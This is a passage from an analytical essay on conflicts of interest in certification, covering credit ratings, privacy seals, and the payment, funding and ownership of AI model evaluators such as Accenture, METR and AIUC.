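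The share of business at stake also seems to matter, as the formula predicts. Duflo and colleagues mention that Strobl and Xia compared ratings from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose.

The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) concludes that ratings paid for by a security's issuer, despite the potential conflict of interest, give investors a stronger and less biased signal than ratings paid for by investors or sponsored by governments. The think tank points out that higher-rated securities defaulted less over ten years than lower-rated ones, even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis.

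That is evidence that the agencies ranked securities in roughly the right order, but all the grades could still have been too high. The distinction matters even more for certificates, most of which are pass or fail. If a certifier lowers the pass mark, buyers can't correct for this by comparing certified products with each other.

Making relying parties pay does not fully solve the problem either, because they may also want leniency. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields. Some investors must hold more capital against bonds with poor ratings, so a generous rating lets them earn the higher yields on risky bonds while holding less capital. A company that buys AI software could have a similar motive. If its managers have already picked a supplier and just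 need a certificate for their records, they may be happy with a certifier that asks few questions.

### Privacy seals and the sites that wanted them

In the early years of online shopping, websites could pay to display a seal as a sign that they respected visitors' privacy. The best-known seal came from TRUSTe, then a non-profit. Its competitor BBBOnLine was linked to the Better Business Bureaus, American associations that handle complaints about companies. TRUSTe charged the sites it certified up to $7,999 a year, and BBBOnLine charged up to $7,000.

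In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked the seals against about half a million popular websites, using data from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software signed up for sites' emails, installed their downloads and recorded any spam or spyware.

| Websites | Number in the sample | Rated untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
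| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to carry it than untrustworthy ones. By Edelman's figures, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew this would have trusted a site less after seeing the seal.

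Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. Sites that visitors have reason to distrust can gain a lot from a seal, so they will apply if the checks are easy to pass. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices, and according to Edelman it had revoked only two certificates in ten years. None of the 28 sites it certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later tests, but 3.4% of the 1,554 on its list in January 2006 were. This comparison shows who joined over time, but it doesn't show how the older sites behaved when they joined.

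TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the findings, saying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification, that every successful applicant had to change something first, and that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. The last point is reasonable, since a site can send a lot of email without breaking its privacy policy. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. But most visitors probably took the seal as a general sign of honesty, and TRUSTe conceded that it "will err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy".

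Payment by the client can't explain why TRUSTe did worse than BBBOnLine, because both depended on it. Edelman attributes the difference to BBBOnLine's more detailed evaluation, which required sites to join a local Better Business Bureau. The comparison is fragile, though, because only three of BBBOnLine's 287 sites failed, and its advantage disappeared when Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads. The firmer conclusion is that TRUSTe's seal could survive for years while misleading visitors.

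### Reputation

Defenders of issuer-pays reply that a certifier's business depends on its reputation, because clients would not pay for certificates that nobody believed. In the formula, a valuable reputation makes *L* large.

The Gujarat trial also offers some support for this. A second paper from the trial, *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms that plants had hired under the old system. Fifteen appeared to understate pollution, some by a lot, but a few reported accurately and still found clients. Firms at the 75th percentile for accuracy earned about 12% more per audit than firms at the 25th, although with so few firms this could be chance. Their clients also faced about 22% fewer costly penalties, such as orders to close.

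The likely reason is that the regulator already knew which auditors were good. A fairly clean plant could hire one of them to show it had nothing to hide. Reputation therefore kept a few auditors honest, but the dirtier plants, which most needed an honest audit, bought cheap, flattering reports from others.

Reputation works only if somebody can tell good certifiers from bad ones and treats their clients differently. Visitors to TRUSTe-certified sites could not tell the difference. After Edelman publicly named several dubious members, a TRUSTe representative said that some were no longer in the programme because he had pointed them out. Outside scrutiny can therefore partly compensate, as long as a researcher has the data and a reason to look.

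### Repeat dealing with relying parties

The certifier may also want to keep the trust of a large relying party. A marine insurer sees certificates for many ships and pays when they sink, so it can notice if one classification society's ships have more accidents than another's. If the insurer then refuses that society's certificates, the society could lose every client who needs the insurer's cover, which could easily outweigh the fees from one shipowner.

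This works best when the relying party is large, keeps records and bears the losses from bad certificates. It works poorly for thousands of small buyers, because each one sees only a few certificates and assumes that someone else has checked the certifier. Big buyers of AI systems could do what the insurer does and record which assessors' clients later had serious incidents, but smaller buyers would benefit only if the big buyers shared or published the results.

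### Liability

Courts can raise *L* by making certifiers pay for harm they negligently failed to prevent. Edelman proposed this for privacy seals. TRUSTe's terms forbade visitors to rely on its seals, and BBBOnLine disclaimed liability for its listings, so neither had made the public an enforceable promise.

In the starting example, suppose a court would add $150 million in damages to the certifier's other losses whenever someone exposed its leniency. The expected loss would rise from $5 million to $12.5 million, and passing a client worth $10 million would no longer be profitable. However, a small certifier might go bankrupt long before it had paid $250 million, in which case the added damages would not deter it. Compulsory insurance could help if the insurer inspected the certifier's work and charged careless firms more.

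Liability is most useful after a large, visible accident that someone can trace to a defect the certifier should have found. It does little about harm spread thinly over many people, such as spam or unfair job rejections, because few victims can afford to sue. It can also make certifiers too strict. Customers rarely sue a certifier for refusing a sound product they would have bought, so a certifier that fears lawsuits may refuse too many products.

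### Why competition cuts either way

Competition makes it easier for clients to leave, so a strict certifier risks losing more in fees. In Gujarat, intense competition among auditors drove the price of an audit below the cost of doing the work. Being strict did not help BBBOnLine grow. It had issued 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it closed the programme to new applicants around the time Edelman finished his study. He thought the likely reason was the small number of participating sites.

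Yet relying parties need competition too. An insurer that stops trusting a certifier can drop it only if there are others, and a new firm with better methods needs a chance to win clients. Competition improves certification when relying parties can judge the work and decide whose certificates count, but worsens it when clients decide and all certificates look alike.

A certifier with no competitors is probably less exposed to client pressure, because a client it refuses has nowhere else to go. In the formula, *F* would be close to zero. This is an advantage of a chokepoint, but the certifier can also overcharge clients or refuse them for bad reasons. The protection is incomplete while the certificate remains voluntary. AIUC has no rival issuer, but it needs well-known companies to pass if AIUC-1 is to become the industry's standard.

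## Who pays for AI assessments, and how payment could change

AIUC can seek customers among all companies that sell AI agents, but assessors of the most capable models have only a few possible clients, the developers of those models. Some of these assessors accept money from the developers, and those that refuse payment still need a developer's permission to see how it trains and guards its models.

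### Anthropic's deal with Accenture

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, hired the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate them. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluation includes attacking the models to find weaknesses, testing their safeguards and assessing their alignment (whether they behave as their developer intends). Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads it. The "embedded" evaluators work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's, and can follow a model through its training and question staff.

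Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic's share may not all go to Accenture, since it could also pay for other evaluators. But in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, and that Anthropic says the money should come from pooled or government sources, neither of which exists yet.

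Anthropic therefore chose the assessor, pays it and agreed the scope with it. Control over publication is less clear. Anthropic says that embedded evaluators can report incidents and tell the public more about risks, but that no standards exist for what they may see or how they should report it. Accenture's freedom to publish presumably depends on its contract.

Accenture also makes money from Claude. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture built around the model, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Stanciuc reports that Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. A damaging evaluation of Claude could make Accenture's own services harder to sell, even if Anthropic never complained.

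OpenAI also promised in September to embed evaluators. It would face the same problem if it chose Accenture, because the two companies have a similar commercial partnership, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Kalkar and colleagues argue that the developer controls the terms whether it commissions a paid evaluation or opts in to an unpaid one.

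### Assessors who take no payment

In October Anthropic gave similar access to a team from METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It relies on donations, including money from the British government's AI Security Institute, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It also refuses donations from frontier developers' employees or at their direction. But it uses large amounts of free computing time on the companies' models.

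Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish its results and that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial test better than Accenture does. Accenture as a whole can survive without Anthropic, but its new evaluation practice may find that harder. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment, which is relevant to the operational test.

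*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions, which is a recent improvement. In September, METR (2026) published an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 under looser terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for METR under terms that predated the October announcement. The deepest access so far led to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research.

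| METR's work in 2026 | What METR had to go on | Anthropic's power over the published text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1, September | Company information, a staff interview and ten business days of access to the model | Could review and edit the summary, which METR then signed off |
| Review of a risk report's section on misalignment, October | The internal risk report alone | Could veto publication or redact any part, but did neither |
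| Assessment of research speed, November | A private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so |

In the November assessment, METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but outsiders cannot check whether each redaction was necessary, and they have to trust METR's reading of the redacted evidence.

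Anthropic names SecureBio as another of its evaluators but does not give the payment terms. SecureBio has reported on the non-public evidence behind one of Anthropic's risk reports. But for Mythos 5.1, *Review of the CB Risk Determination* found that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of its non-public evidence on chemical and biological risks. A developer that invites its assessors can also decide which models they assess.

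### Does access create the same pressure as payment?

An unpaid assessor can still lose a lot if developers stop giving it access. METR does its most distinctive work with information that only developers can provide, and donors may give partly because METR has that access. An assessor that expects to need access again has a reason to soften its criticism. For such an assessor, *F* in the earlier formula would be the value of future access instead of future fees.

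METR's record gives some evidence against this worry. In May 2026 METR (2026) said publicly that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected the company to revise the text. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic gave METR deeper access between the two disagreements, so the first evidently did not end the relationship.

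Two published disagreements with one developer are limited evidence. Outsiders cannot count the criticisms an assessor softened or the questions it never asked. Anthropic also wants a reputation for openness, which cutting off METR would hurt. A developer that cared less about its reputation could withdraw access after the first bad report, and the assessor would know this in advance.

An assessor that takes no payment from the companies it assesses is freer to displease them. If Anthropic cut off METR's access, METR could still keep its staff, because donors fund their salaries. METR said in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. An assessor that depended on Anthropic's fees would lose both its access and its income.

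### Donors and former colleagues

Donors who fund AI evaluation can also have financial interests in AI companies. In an open letter on the conditions for embedded evaluation, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, called for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of the forum's members do not meet this standard, because billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that support these members, and staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators.

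Bak-Coleman gives the example of Page Hedley, who was OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, then worked at a charity that funds AI safety, and now runs the evaluator Guidelight. He also mentions Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, who was a founding adviser to another evaluator, Transluce. An author list from January 2026 gives Dattani's affiliation as AIUC.

These links are ways that influence could reach an assessor, but they are not evidence that it changed any finding. A former OpenAI employee may also be best able to spot what OpenAI leaves out. Bak-Coleman replies that independence depends partly on whether outsiders can reasonably believe in it. He asks readers to imagine oil companies' investors funding the charities that support a pollution inspector. Under METR's own conflict policy, the test is similarly whether a reasonable outsider who knew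 of every conflict would trust the assessment materially less.

### Why a few large clients matter

The small number of frontier developers makes assessors' dependence on their clients worse than it is in shipping. Under the earlier formula, a certifier that would be ruined by exposure gains by protecting a client if that client's share of its income is greater than the chance of exposure. An assessor that earns its income in equal parts from five AI developers would therefore gain by protecting any one of them if the chance of exposure were below 20%. For a classification society with 100 equal clients, the chance would have to be below 1%.

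A classification society can also replace a lost shipowner more easily than an AI assessor with five developers as clients could replace one of them, since there may be no sixth. An assessor that specializes in frontier models would find it almost impossible to meet the RO Code's limit on dependence on one client.

The difference in size adds to the imbalance, because a client that can easily afford several assessors has less to fear from losing one. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said that each of its main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. Anthropic's planned average spending of $200 million a year is 40 times that amount.

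Developers have a limited choice of assessors because so few people can assess frontier models. If a respected assessor publicly resigned, a developer might struggle to find an equally credible replacement. This gives well-known assessors some bargaining power, but it gives little to a new firm looking for its first contract.

### What conflict-of-interest rules can and cannot do

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for this problem. Assessors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms of engagement would stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. People who moved between a developer and an auditor would have to wait before working on matters involving their former employer. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Transluce and AIUC, so some likely auditors have accepted in principle that they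 need such limits.

Standard terms would be an improvement. METR worked for Anthropic under at least three sets of publication rights in about two months, and readers had to check the notes on each report to learn who could change what. If every developer had to accept the same terms, an assessor could not win business by giving up its right to publish.

Waiting periods keep experienced people idle in a field that has too few of them. A long waiting period might also discourage engineers from becoming auditors.

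Kalkar and colleagues endorse 2025 guidance, led by Conrad Stosz of Transluce, that bars people from evaluating a company if they or an immediate family member directly own shares in it. They also say AI assessors should not sell advice or repairs to a developer they evaluate, an idea they borrow from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law that bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

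Even if none of Accenture's evaluators owned Anthropic shares and the firm did not advise Anthropic, another part of Accenture could keep selling services built around Claude to other businesses. To address this conflict, a rule would have to cover the assessor's income from the developer's products as well as its income from the developer.

Disclosure would reveal that relationship, but a buyer who learns of a conflict cannot tell how much it changed the result, and may have no unconflicted report to use instead. Disclosure also leaves the assessor's incentives unchanged, which is why Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on other ways to pay for assessments.

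### A pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues would let developers pay but not choose. Their scheme would work roughly as follows:

1. A legislature decides which AI systems need outside assessment and obliges the companies responsible to pay a fee in advance. The fee depends on the expected work, with a sliding scale for smaller firms.
2. An oversight body decides which assessors are qualified. A separately governed fund administrator collects the money.
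3. Qualified assessors bid for a job by submitting a plan that sets out the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need.
4. A committee with fixed terms checks their competence first and compares prices only among the adequate bids. It can also rotate the work.
5. The company may object that an assessor has a conflict or lacks a qualification, but it cannot choose another.
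6. The administrator pays when the assessor reaches agreed milestones, such as delivering its evidence. A favourable finding earns no bonus, and neither does a long list of failures.
7. A protected reserve pays for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original assessor can block.

Disputes over access would go to an arbitrator. An assessor could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer could not pass the assessment by withholding information. Without such provisions, assessors paid from a central fund would be in METR's position, still dependent on the developer's goodwill for access even though they don't take its money.

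The precedents support only parts of the plan. American listed companies pay for a board that oversees auditors, but each company hires its own auditor. Drug manufacturers pay fees for the review of new medicines, but a government agency reviews them. The Gujarat trial comes closest, because it combined central payment with random assignment. However, the researchers had many plants and several audit firms to pair with each other.

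Independent funding bodies are weaker when the law doesn't require companies to pay into them. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust, with its own trustees, for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on Meta's platforms. But the Board still relies on Meta to top up the money. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar neutral body to assign auditors in the United States, but companies would opt in to its fees, so a developer that expected a harsh auditor could stay out.

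A compulsory fund would do more than the present system to prevent a single client from capturing an assessor. The main risk would then be capture of the administrator, whose approval every assessor would need to get work. Developers would lobby over its rules, and a government might press it to favour a national company or punish a foreign one. Fixed terms and published criteria would help, but they could not remove the administrator's power.

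Developers would bear the cost and could pass some of it on to customers. A shortage of expertise is harder to fix by changing how assessors are paid. If only two firms can assess a new kind of model and one has a conflict of interest, the committee has no real choice. Kalkar and colleagues would use part of the fund to support training, shared methods and new entrants, but these efforts would take time to produce results.

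A national fund could require foreign developers to pay before selling in its market. If twenty countries had such funds, the same model could be assessed twenty times unless the funds accepted each other's assessments. Buyers abroad would also need access to the findings. Under the proposal, companies that deploy a model would receive the results relevant to their use, and the public would get a short statement of the assessment's scope, result and limits.

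### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers argues that the main flaw in current legislative bills on private assessors is that they let developers choose and pay their own assessors. It proposes instead that the law require developers to carry liability insurance for harm their AI causes. Before selling a policy, an insurer would have to assess the risk, using its own staff or an outside assessor, and set a price. An insurer that was too lenient would have to pay the resulting claims.

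Suppose an insurance policy pays up to $500 million, and a careful developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a claim that size. The insurer's expected cost is $5 million a year. For a careless developer with a 3% chance, it is $15 million. An insurer that mistakes the careless developer for the careful one undercharges it by $10 million a year, so it has good reason to pay for an honest assessment. A developer could still shop for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would be risking its own capital.

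An insurer has no financial incentive to prevent damage beyond its coverage limit. If the limit is $500 million or less, an accident causing $100 billion in damage would cost the insurer no more than one causing $500 million. Yet the larger losses are the ones that most worry people who study catastrophes. Raising the limit would help only if insurers had enough capital to pay the larger claims.

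AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests raising money from investors to cover the cost of an AI catastrophe. A developer would sell "catastrophe bonds" through a separate legal entity, which would hold the investors' money as collateral. In normal years, the developer would pay the investors interest. If a defined AI catastrophe occurred, the investors would lose some or all of their money to pay for it. A regulator could require a minimum amount of these bonds as a condition of a licence.

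Insurers might also have more reason than developers to invest in safety. The Institute for Law and AI draws an analogy with fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but gets nothing for protecting them, whereas an insurer that covers most of the street gains from every fire it prevents. Because there are only a few frontier developers, one insurer could cover much of the industry and pay for safety research that all the developers used.

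Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a related idea, in which developers share liability for one another's catastrophic failures and might insure themselves through a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms do. Each developer would have a financial reason to watch its rivals. But because the developers would control the insurer, they might agree on lenient assessments.

The practical obstacle is that insurers know little about AI risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or verify the controls they claim to have. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers priced the risk without building a way to verify customers' security. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, AIG, Great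 American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. If few insurers were willing to sell the compulsory cover, those few could decide which developers stayed in business.

Insurers would also have to hire from the same small pool of experts as everyone else. Premiums would burden small developers without a long safety record the most, though a law could exempt those whose models posed little danger.

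Insurance works across borders more easily than a national fund because one policy can cover harm in many countries, as marine insurers have shown for centuries. The effect of insurance would still depend on where victims can sue. If people in a country with slow or expensive courts rarely won damages, an insurer would have little reason to look for faults that mainly hurt them.

### Direct public funding

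A government could instead pay for assessments from taxes. The legislature would set a budget, and a public institute would test models itself or hire outsiders. The institute would choose the questions and publish the results. The assessor would then receive no fees from the developer, but public money alone would not have stopped Anthropic from redacting METR's report. The institute would still need a legal right to see the evidence.

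Public funding for AI assessors already exists on a small scale, since Britain's AI Security Institute gives money to METR. Government and industry can also share the cost. Kalkar and colleagues cite the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers. The institute keeps its funders away from the committees that review its research.

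A rich country could probably afford a few projects of the size METR described, at about $5 million each. Matching Anthropic's planned $200 million a year would be much harder to get approved, particularly if politicians had to explain why taxpayers should pay to check very wealthy companies. Governments would also have trouble hiring, because developers can outbid most of them for the people who understand their models.

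Government funding replaces commercial pressure with political control. Kalkar and colleagues warn of funding restrictions and changes of government, and the Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made American agencies less independent of the president's party. A government that wants its own developers to win a technological race might prefer not to publish bad news about them.

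Foreign buyers could use a public institute's findings for free, which would help countries with no assessors of their own. But buyers would have reason to be cautious about the findings when the institute assessed a developer backed by its own government or by a rival government. Several countries could reduce that problem by funding one institute together, so that no single government controlled its budget. They would still need the developers' home countries to let the institute's staff in.

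## Who owns the certifier, and what a sale can change

Better ways of paying assessors would achieve little if a developer could buy an assessor. A certifier's owners appoint its directors, set its profit targets and can sell it. The buyers and insurers who rely on its certificates usually have no say in these decisions and may not hear about them.

Four changes of ownership cause concern:

1. Investors seeking profit take over a certifier that used to serve a public purpose.
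2. A client, or an investor in a client, buys the certifier.
3. A foreign state gains control of it.
4. Certifiers merge until too few are left.

### What passes to the buyer

A certifier's buyer may acquire a standard, which it can then rewrite, and a certification mark, which keeps the reputation it earned under the previous owner. The buyer also gets the client files, including any code and test results. If the certifier approves auditors, the buyer gains that power too.

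| Asset | Sale of an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier | Sale of AIUC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Stays with ISO and IEC | Passes to the buyer |
| Mark | Only the certifier's own mark passes | The AIUC-1 mark passes |
| Client files | Pass, within the limits of client contracts | Pass, within the same limits |
| Approval of auditors | Stays with accreditation bodies | Passes to the buyer |

An accredited certifier must also tell its accreditor about a change of ownership, and the accreditor can then check whether the new owner threatens the certifier's impartiality. AIUC-1 has no outside accreditor. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that AIUC-1's claim to be a standard rests on AIUC's own authority.

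### From non-profit to company

TRUSTe, whose privacy seal Edelman found to be a bad sign on a website, was a non-profit until July 2008. It then became a for-profit company and took venture capital. In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused it of deceiving consumers. TRUSTe had told the public that it reviewed certified sites every year, but the FTC alleged that it had skipped the review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle the case.

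The missed reviews began two years before TRUSTe became a for-profit company, so the profit motive does not explain why they started. The FTC's total combines the years before and after the conversion, so it does not show whether reviews then became rarer. The new owners did let the problem continue for more than four years.

The FTC's other charge concerned TRUSTe's 2008 change from non-profit to for-profit ownership. Some certified websites still described TRUSTe as a non-profit after the change, and TRUSTe renewed their certificates without making them correct this. Visitors could therefore wrongly believe that a non-profit had certified the site.

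UL, whose mark appears on electrical goods, made a similar change more gradually. It began in 1894 as a laboratory backed by fire insurers and was a non-profit for over a century. In 2012 it moved its testing and certification work into a for-profit company, now called UL Solutions, which listed on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024. UL Standards & Engagement, the non-profit that publishes UL's standards, sold the shares and received the proceeds, but kept most of the votes.

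Critics of such a listing fear that shareholders will press for growth and that the easiest way to grow is to please clients. Nobody appears to have compared the strictness of UL's tests before and after its listing, so this fear is untested for UL. The split offers some protection because UL Solutions cannot rewrite the standards by itself. But much of the non-profit's wealth is in UL Solutions shares, so it too gains from standards that bring the certifier more work.

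AI assessors need expensive staff and computing power, and a company can raise money for these more easily than a non-profit because it can sell shares. METR, a non-profit, has to persuade donors. An assessor with too little money may miss as many faults as one that puts profit first.

### Laboratories with Chinese state owners

The clearest official rules on who may own a certifier come from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates devices that emit radio waves, such as phones and routers. Private laboratories test many of these devices, private certification bodies decide whether to approve them, and accreditation bodies check the laboratories.

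The FCC order *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities*, adopted in May 2025, excludes all three kinds of organisation from this work if a "prohibited entity" owns or controls them. Prohibited entities include companies on several American security lists and the governments that the US Department of Commerce calls foreign adversaries, including China's. A stake of 10% in the shares or votes counts as ownership, and a smaller stake can still lead to exclusion if it comes with control. Each organisation must also report every holder of 5% or more.

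The order excludes laboratories based on who owns them, wherever they are. It would exclude a Chinese state laboratory in Germany but not, on ownership grounds, a German company's laboratory in China. This matters because laboratories in China test about 75% of the devices certified for the American market. In the same order, the FCC asked whether to extend the ban to organisations under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction, which could exclude Western-owned laboratories in China too.

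Most of the rules took effect in September 2025, and FCC (2025) announced on 8 September that it was starting proceedings to withdraw recognition from seven laboratories that the Chinese government owned or controlled. Recognition of four others had already expired. Two of the seven, UL-CCIC and TUV Rheinland-CCIC Ningbo, faced proceedings even though they were joint ventures between a well-known Western certifier and CCIC, a Chinese state-owned inspection group.

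The FCC argues that laboratories and certification bodies receive confidential information about communications equipment, which a hostile owner could exploit. In its September announcement, it relied on who owned the laboratories and did not accuse any of them of faking a test or leaking a design. Supporters of the rule can reply that spying is hard to detect, so a government that waits for proof will act too late. That reply is weaker for faked tests, because a regulator can retest a sample of devices, as the engineering colleges remeasured factory smoke in Gujarat.

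Other governments could use the same reasoning to exclude American firms. China could bar American-owned AI assessors from its market, and a buyer in Brazil or Indonesia who relies on AIUC-1 already depends on a foreign-owned certifier. The FCC's lists reflect American foreign policy, so another government that adopted a similar rule would need its own list. An AI developer selling worldwide might then need a different assessor for each group of countries.

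### UL and the Cyber Trust Mark

UL also lost a public role in the United States because of its links to China. In March 2024 the FCC created the Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary label for internet-connected devices that meet security requirements. It chose UL as lead administrator, to oversee the other companies in the programme. The rules already barred companies with foreign-adversary owners from administering the label.

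In June 2025, under a new chairman, Brendan Carr, the FCC paused the programme and began investigating UL over its Chinese joint venture and its laboratories in China. UL resigned in a letter dated 19 December, saying that it had "delivered many of the foundational elements" of the role, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It also cited "other considerations".

Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026) reports that the Commission invited applications for a replacement administrator until 28 January 2026. By then the FCC had approved 11 laboratories to do the testing but had not fully launched the label, almost two years after creating it.

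Carr said that an administrator had to be "pretty clean" about ties to China. His fellow commissioner Anna Gomez thought UL's ties were easy to deal with and did not justify the pause. She had a point, because CCIC was UL's partner in a laboratory and did not own UL. The FCC could have kept UL as administrator and barred the joint venture from testing for the label. Instead, shoppers had to wait longer for a label meant to help them avoid insecure devices.

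### Mergers and buyouts

Certifiers attract investors because laws and customers require certification, which keeps demand steady. *Triton in talks to carve out Bureau Veritas' fuel testing and inspection* (McGlashan, 2026) attributes private equity's interest in the sector to "highly predictable revenues" that regulation supports. Private equity firms buy companies with their investors' money, often along with loans, and usually aim to sell within several years.

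The biggest deal of 2026 is the purchase of Intertek, a British testing and certification group, by the Swedish investment firm EQT. EQT's *Recommended Final Cash Offer* values Intertek's shares at about £9.3 billion. Shareholders backed the sale in August with 98.72% of the vote, according to Intertek's *Results of Court Meeting and General Meeting*. BFM Bourse's *Bruxelles donne son feu vert au rachat d'Intertek par EQT* reports that the European Commission has cleared it.

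A merger between SGS of Switzerland and Bureau Veritas of France would have been much larger. Bureau Veritas classifies ships and certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001. The two companies disclosed their talks on 15 January 2025 (Bureau Veritas, *Statement*, 2025), and twelve days later SGS (2025) announced that the talks had ended without an agreement. Bloomberg's *SGS, Bureau Veritas Said to Abandon $33 Billion Tie-Up Over Risk* reports that neither company gave a reason, and that Bureau Veritas still had a "strong belief in the value of consolidation".

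Bureau Veritas has since become a possible takeover target itself. ABC Bourse's *Advent International étudie le rachat de Bureau Veritas* (2026) reported on 25 November that Advent, an American private equity firm, was considering a bid. Bureau Veritas (2026) replied the same day that it was not in talks with Advent.

| Deal | Latest position | Effect on the number of large certifiers |
|---|---|---|
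| SGS and Bureau Veritas | Talks ended in January 2025 | Would have merged two into one |
| Triton and Bureau Veritas' fuel-testing business, for €470 million | In talks in June 2026 | None |
| EQT and Intertek | Completion expected by March 2027 | None |
| Advent and Bureau Veritas | Bureau Veritas denied talks in November 2026 | None |

Three of the four deals would therefore change a certifier's owner without reducing anyone's choice of certifier. A private equity owner, however, may plan to sell before mistakes come to light. If EQT expected to sell Intertek after five years, for example, it would have less reason to fear a scandal ten years away, unless the next buyer could see it coming. A careful buyer would inspect Intertek's work before paying, which gives EQT some reason to keep standards up.

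Whether a merger leaves too few certifiers depends on how many there were before it. Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of a market and adding the results. A market of twenty certifiers with 5% each scores 500 (20 × 5²). If two of them merge, the score rises only to 550.

If a scheme has five approved assessors, the most that Connecticut's pilot allows, and each does 20% of the work, the score is 2,000. A merger of two would raise it to 2,800. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a merger was presumed harmful if it raised the score by more than 100 and left it above 1,800. General certification under ISO/IEC 42001 is probably closer to the first case, and the assessment of frontier models to the second.

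### Who owns AIUC

AIUC has raised about $55 million. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that NFDG, the investment firm of former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman, led the first round of $15 million. Other investors included the venture firm Emergence and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. The CODEW's *Startup Funding Watch* (2026) reports a further $40 million in September 2026.

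AIUC's managers also have links to AI developers and their assessors. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, was Anthropic's first product hire, and his co-founder Rajiv Dattani came from METR. Friedman joined Meta's AI laboratory soon after investing. Anthropic and Meta both make AI agents, so people with ties to possible clients own part of the certifier.

This is a mild form of the second risk. Mann invested personally, and individual investors in a start-up rarely control it. There is no evidence that any of these people has influenced a certificate. An outsider would still want to know about the links if AIUC certified an agent from Anthropic or Meta.

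AIUC's combination of roles matters more than its current shareholders. AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates, approves the auditors and sells insurance that certification makes available. *What to Make of AIUC-1* cites Zack Korman, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. For instance, AIUC could make the standard easier to meet in order to sell more insurance. An auditor that thought the standard or a test was too weak would have to criticise the company whose approval it needed.

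AIUC's founders answer that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since they would lose money if a certified agent caused damage. Neely (2026) similarly argues in *AIUC $40m* that an underwriter who prices AI failures disciplines companies faster than any framework document. AIUC would also learn from claims which controls work and could revise the standard accordingly. A standards committee without an insurance business might take years to learn the same thing.

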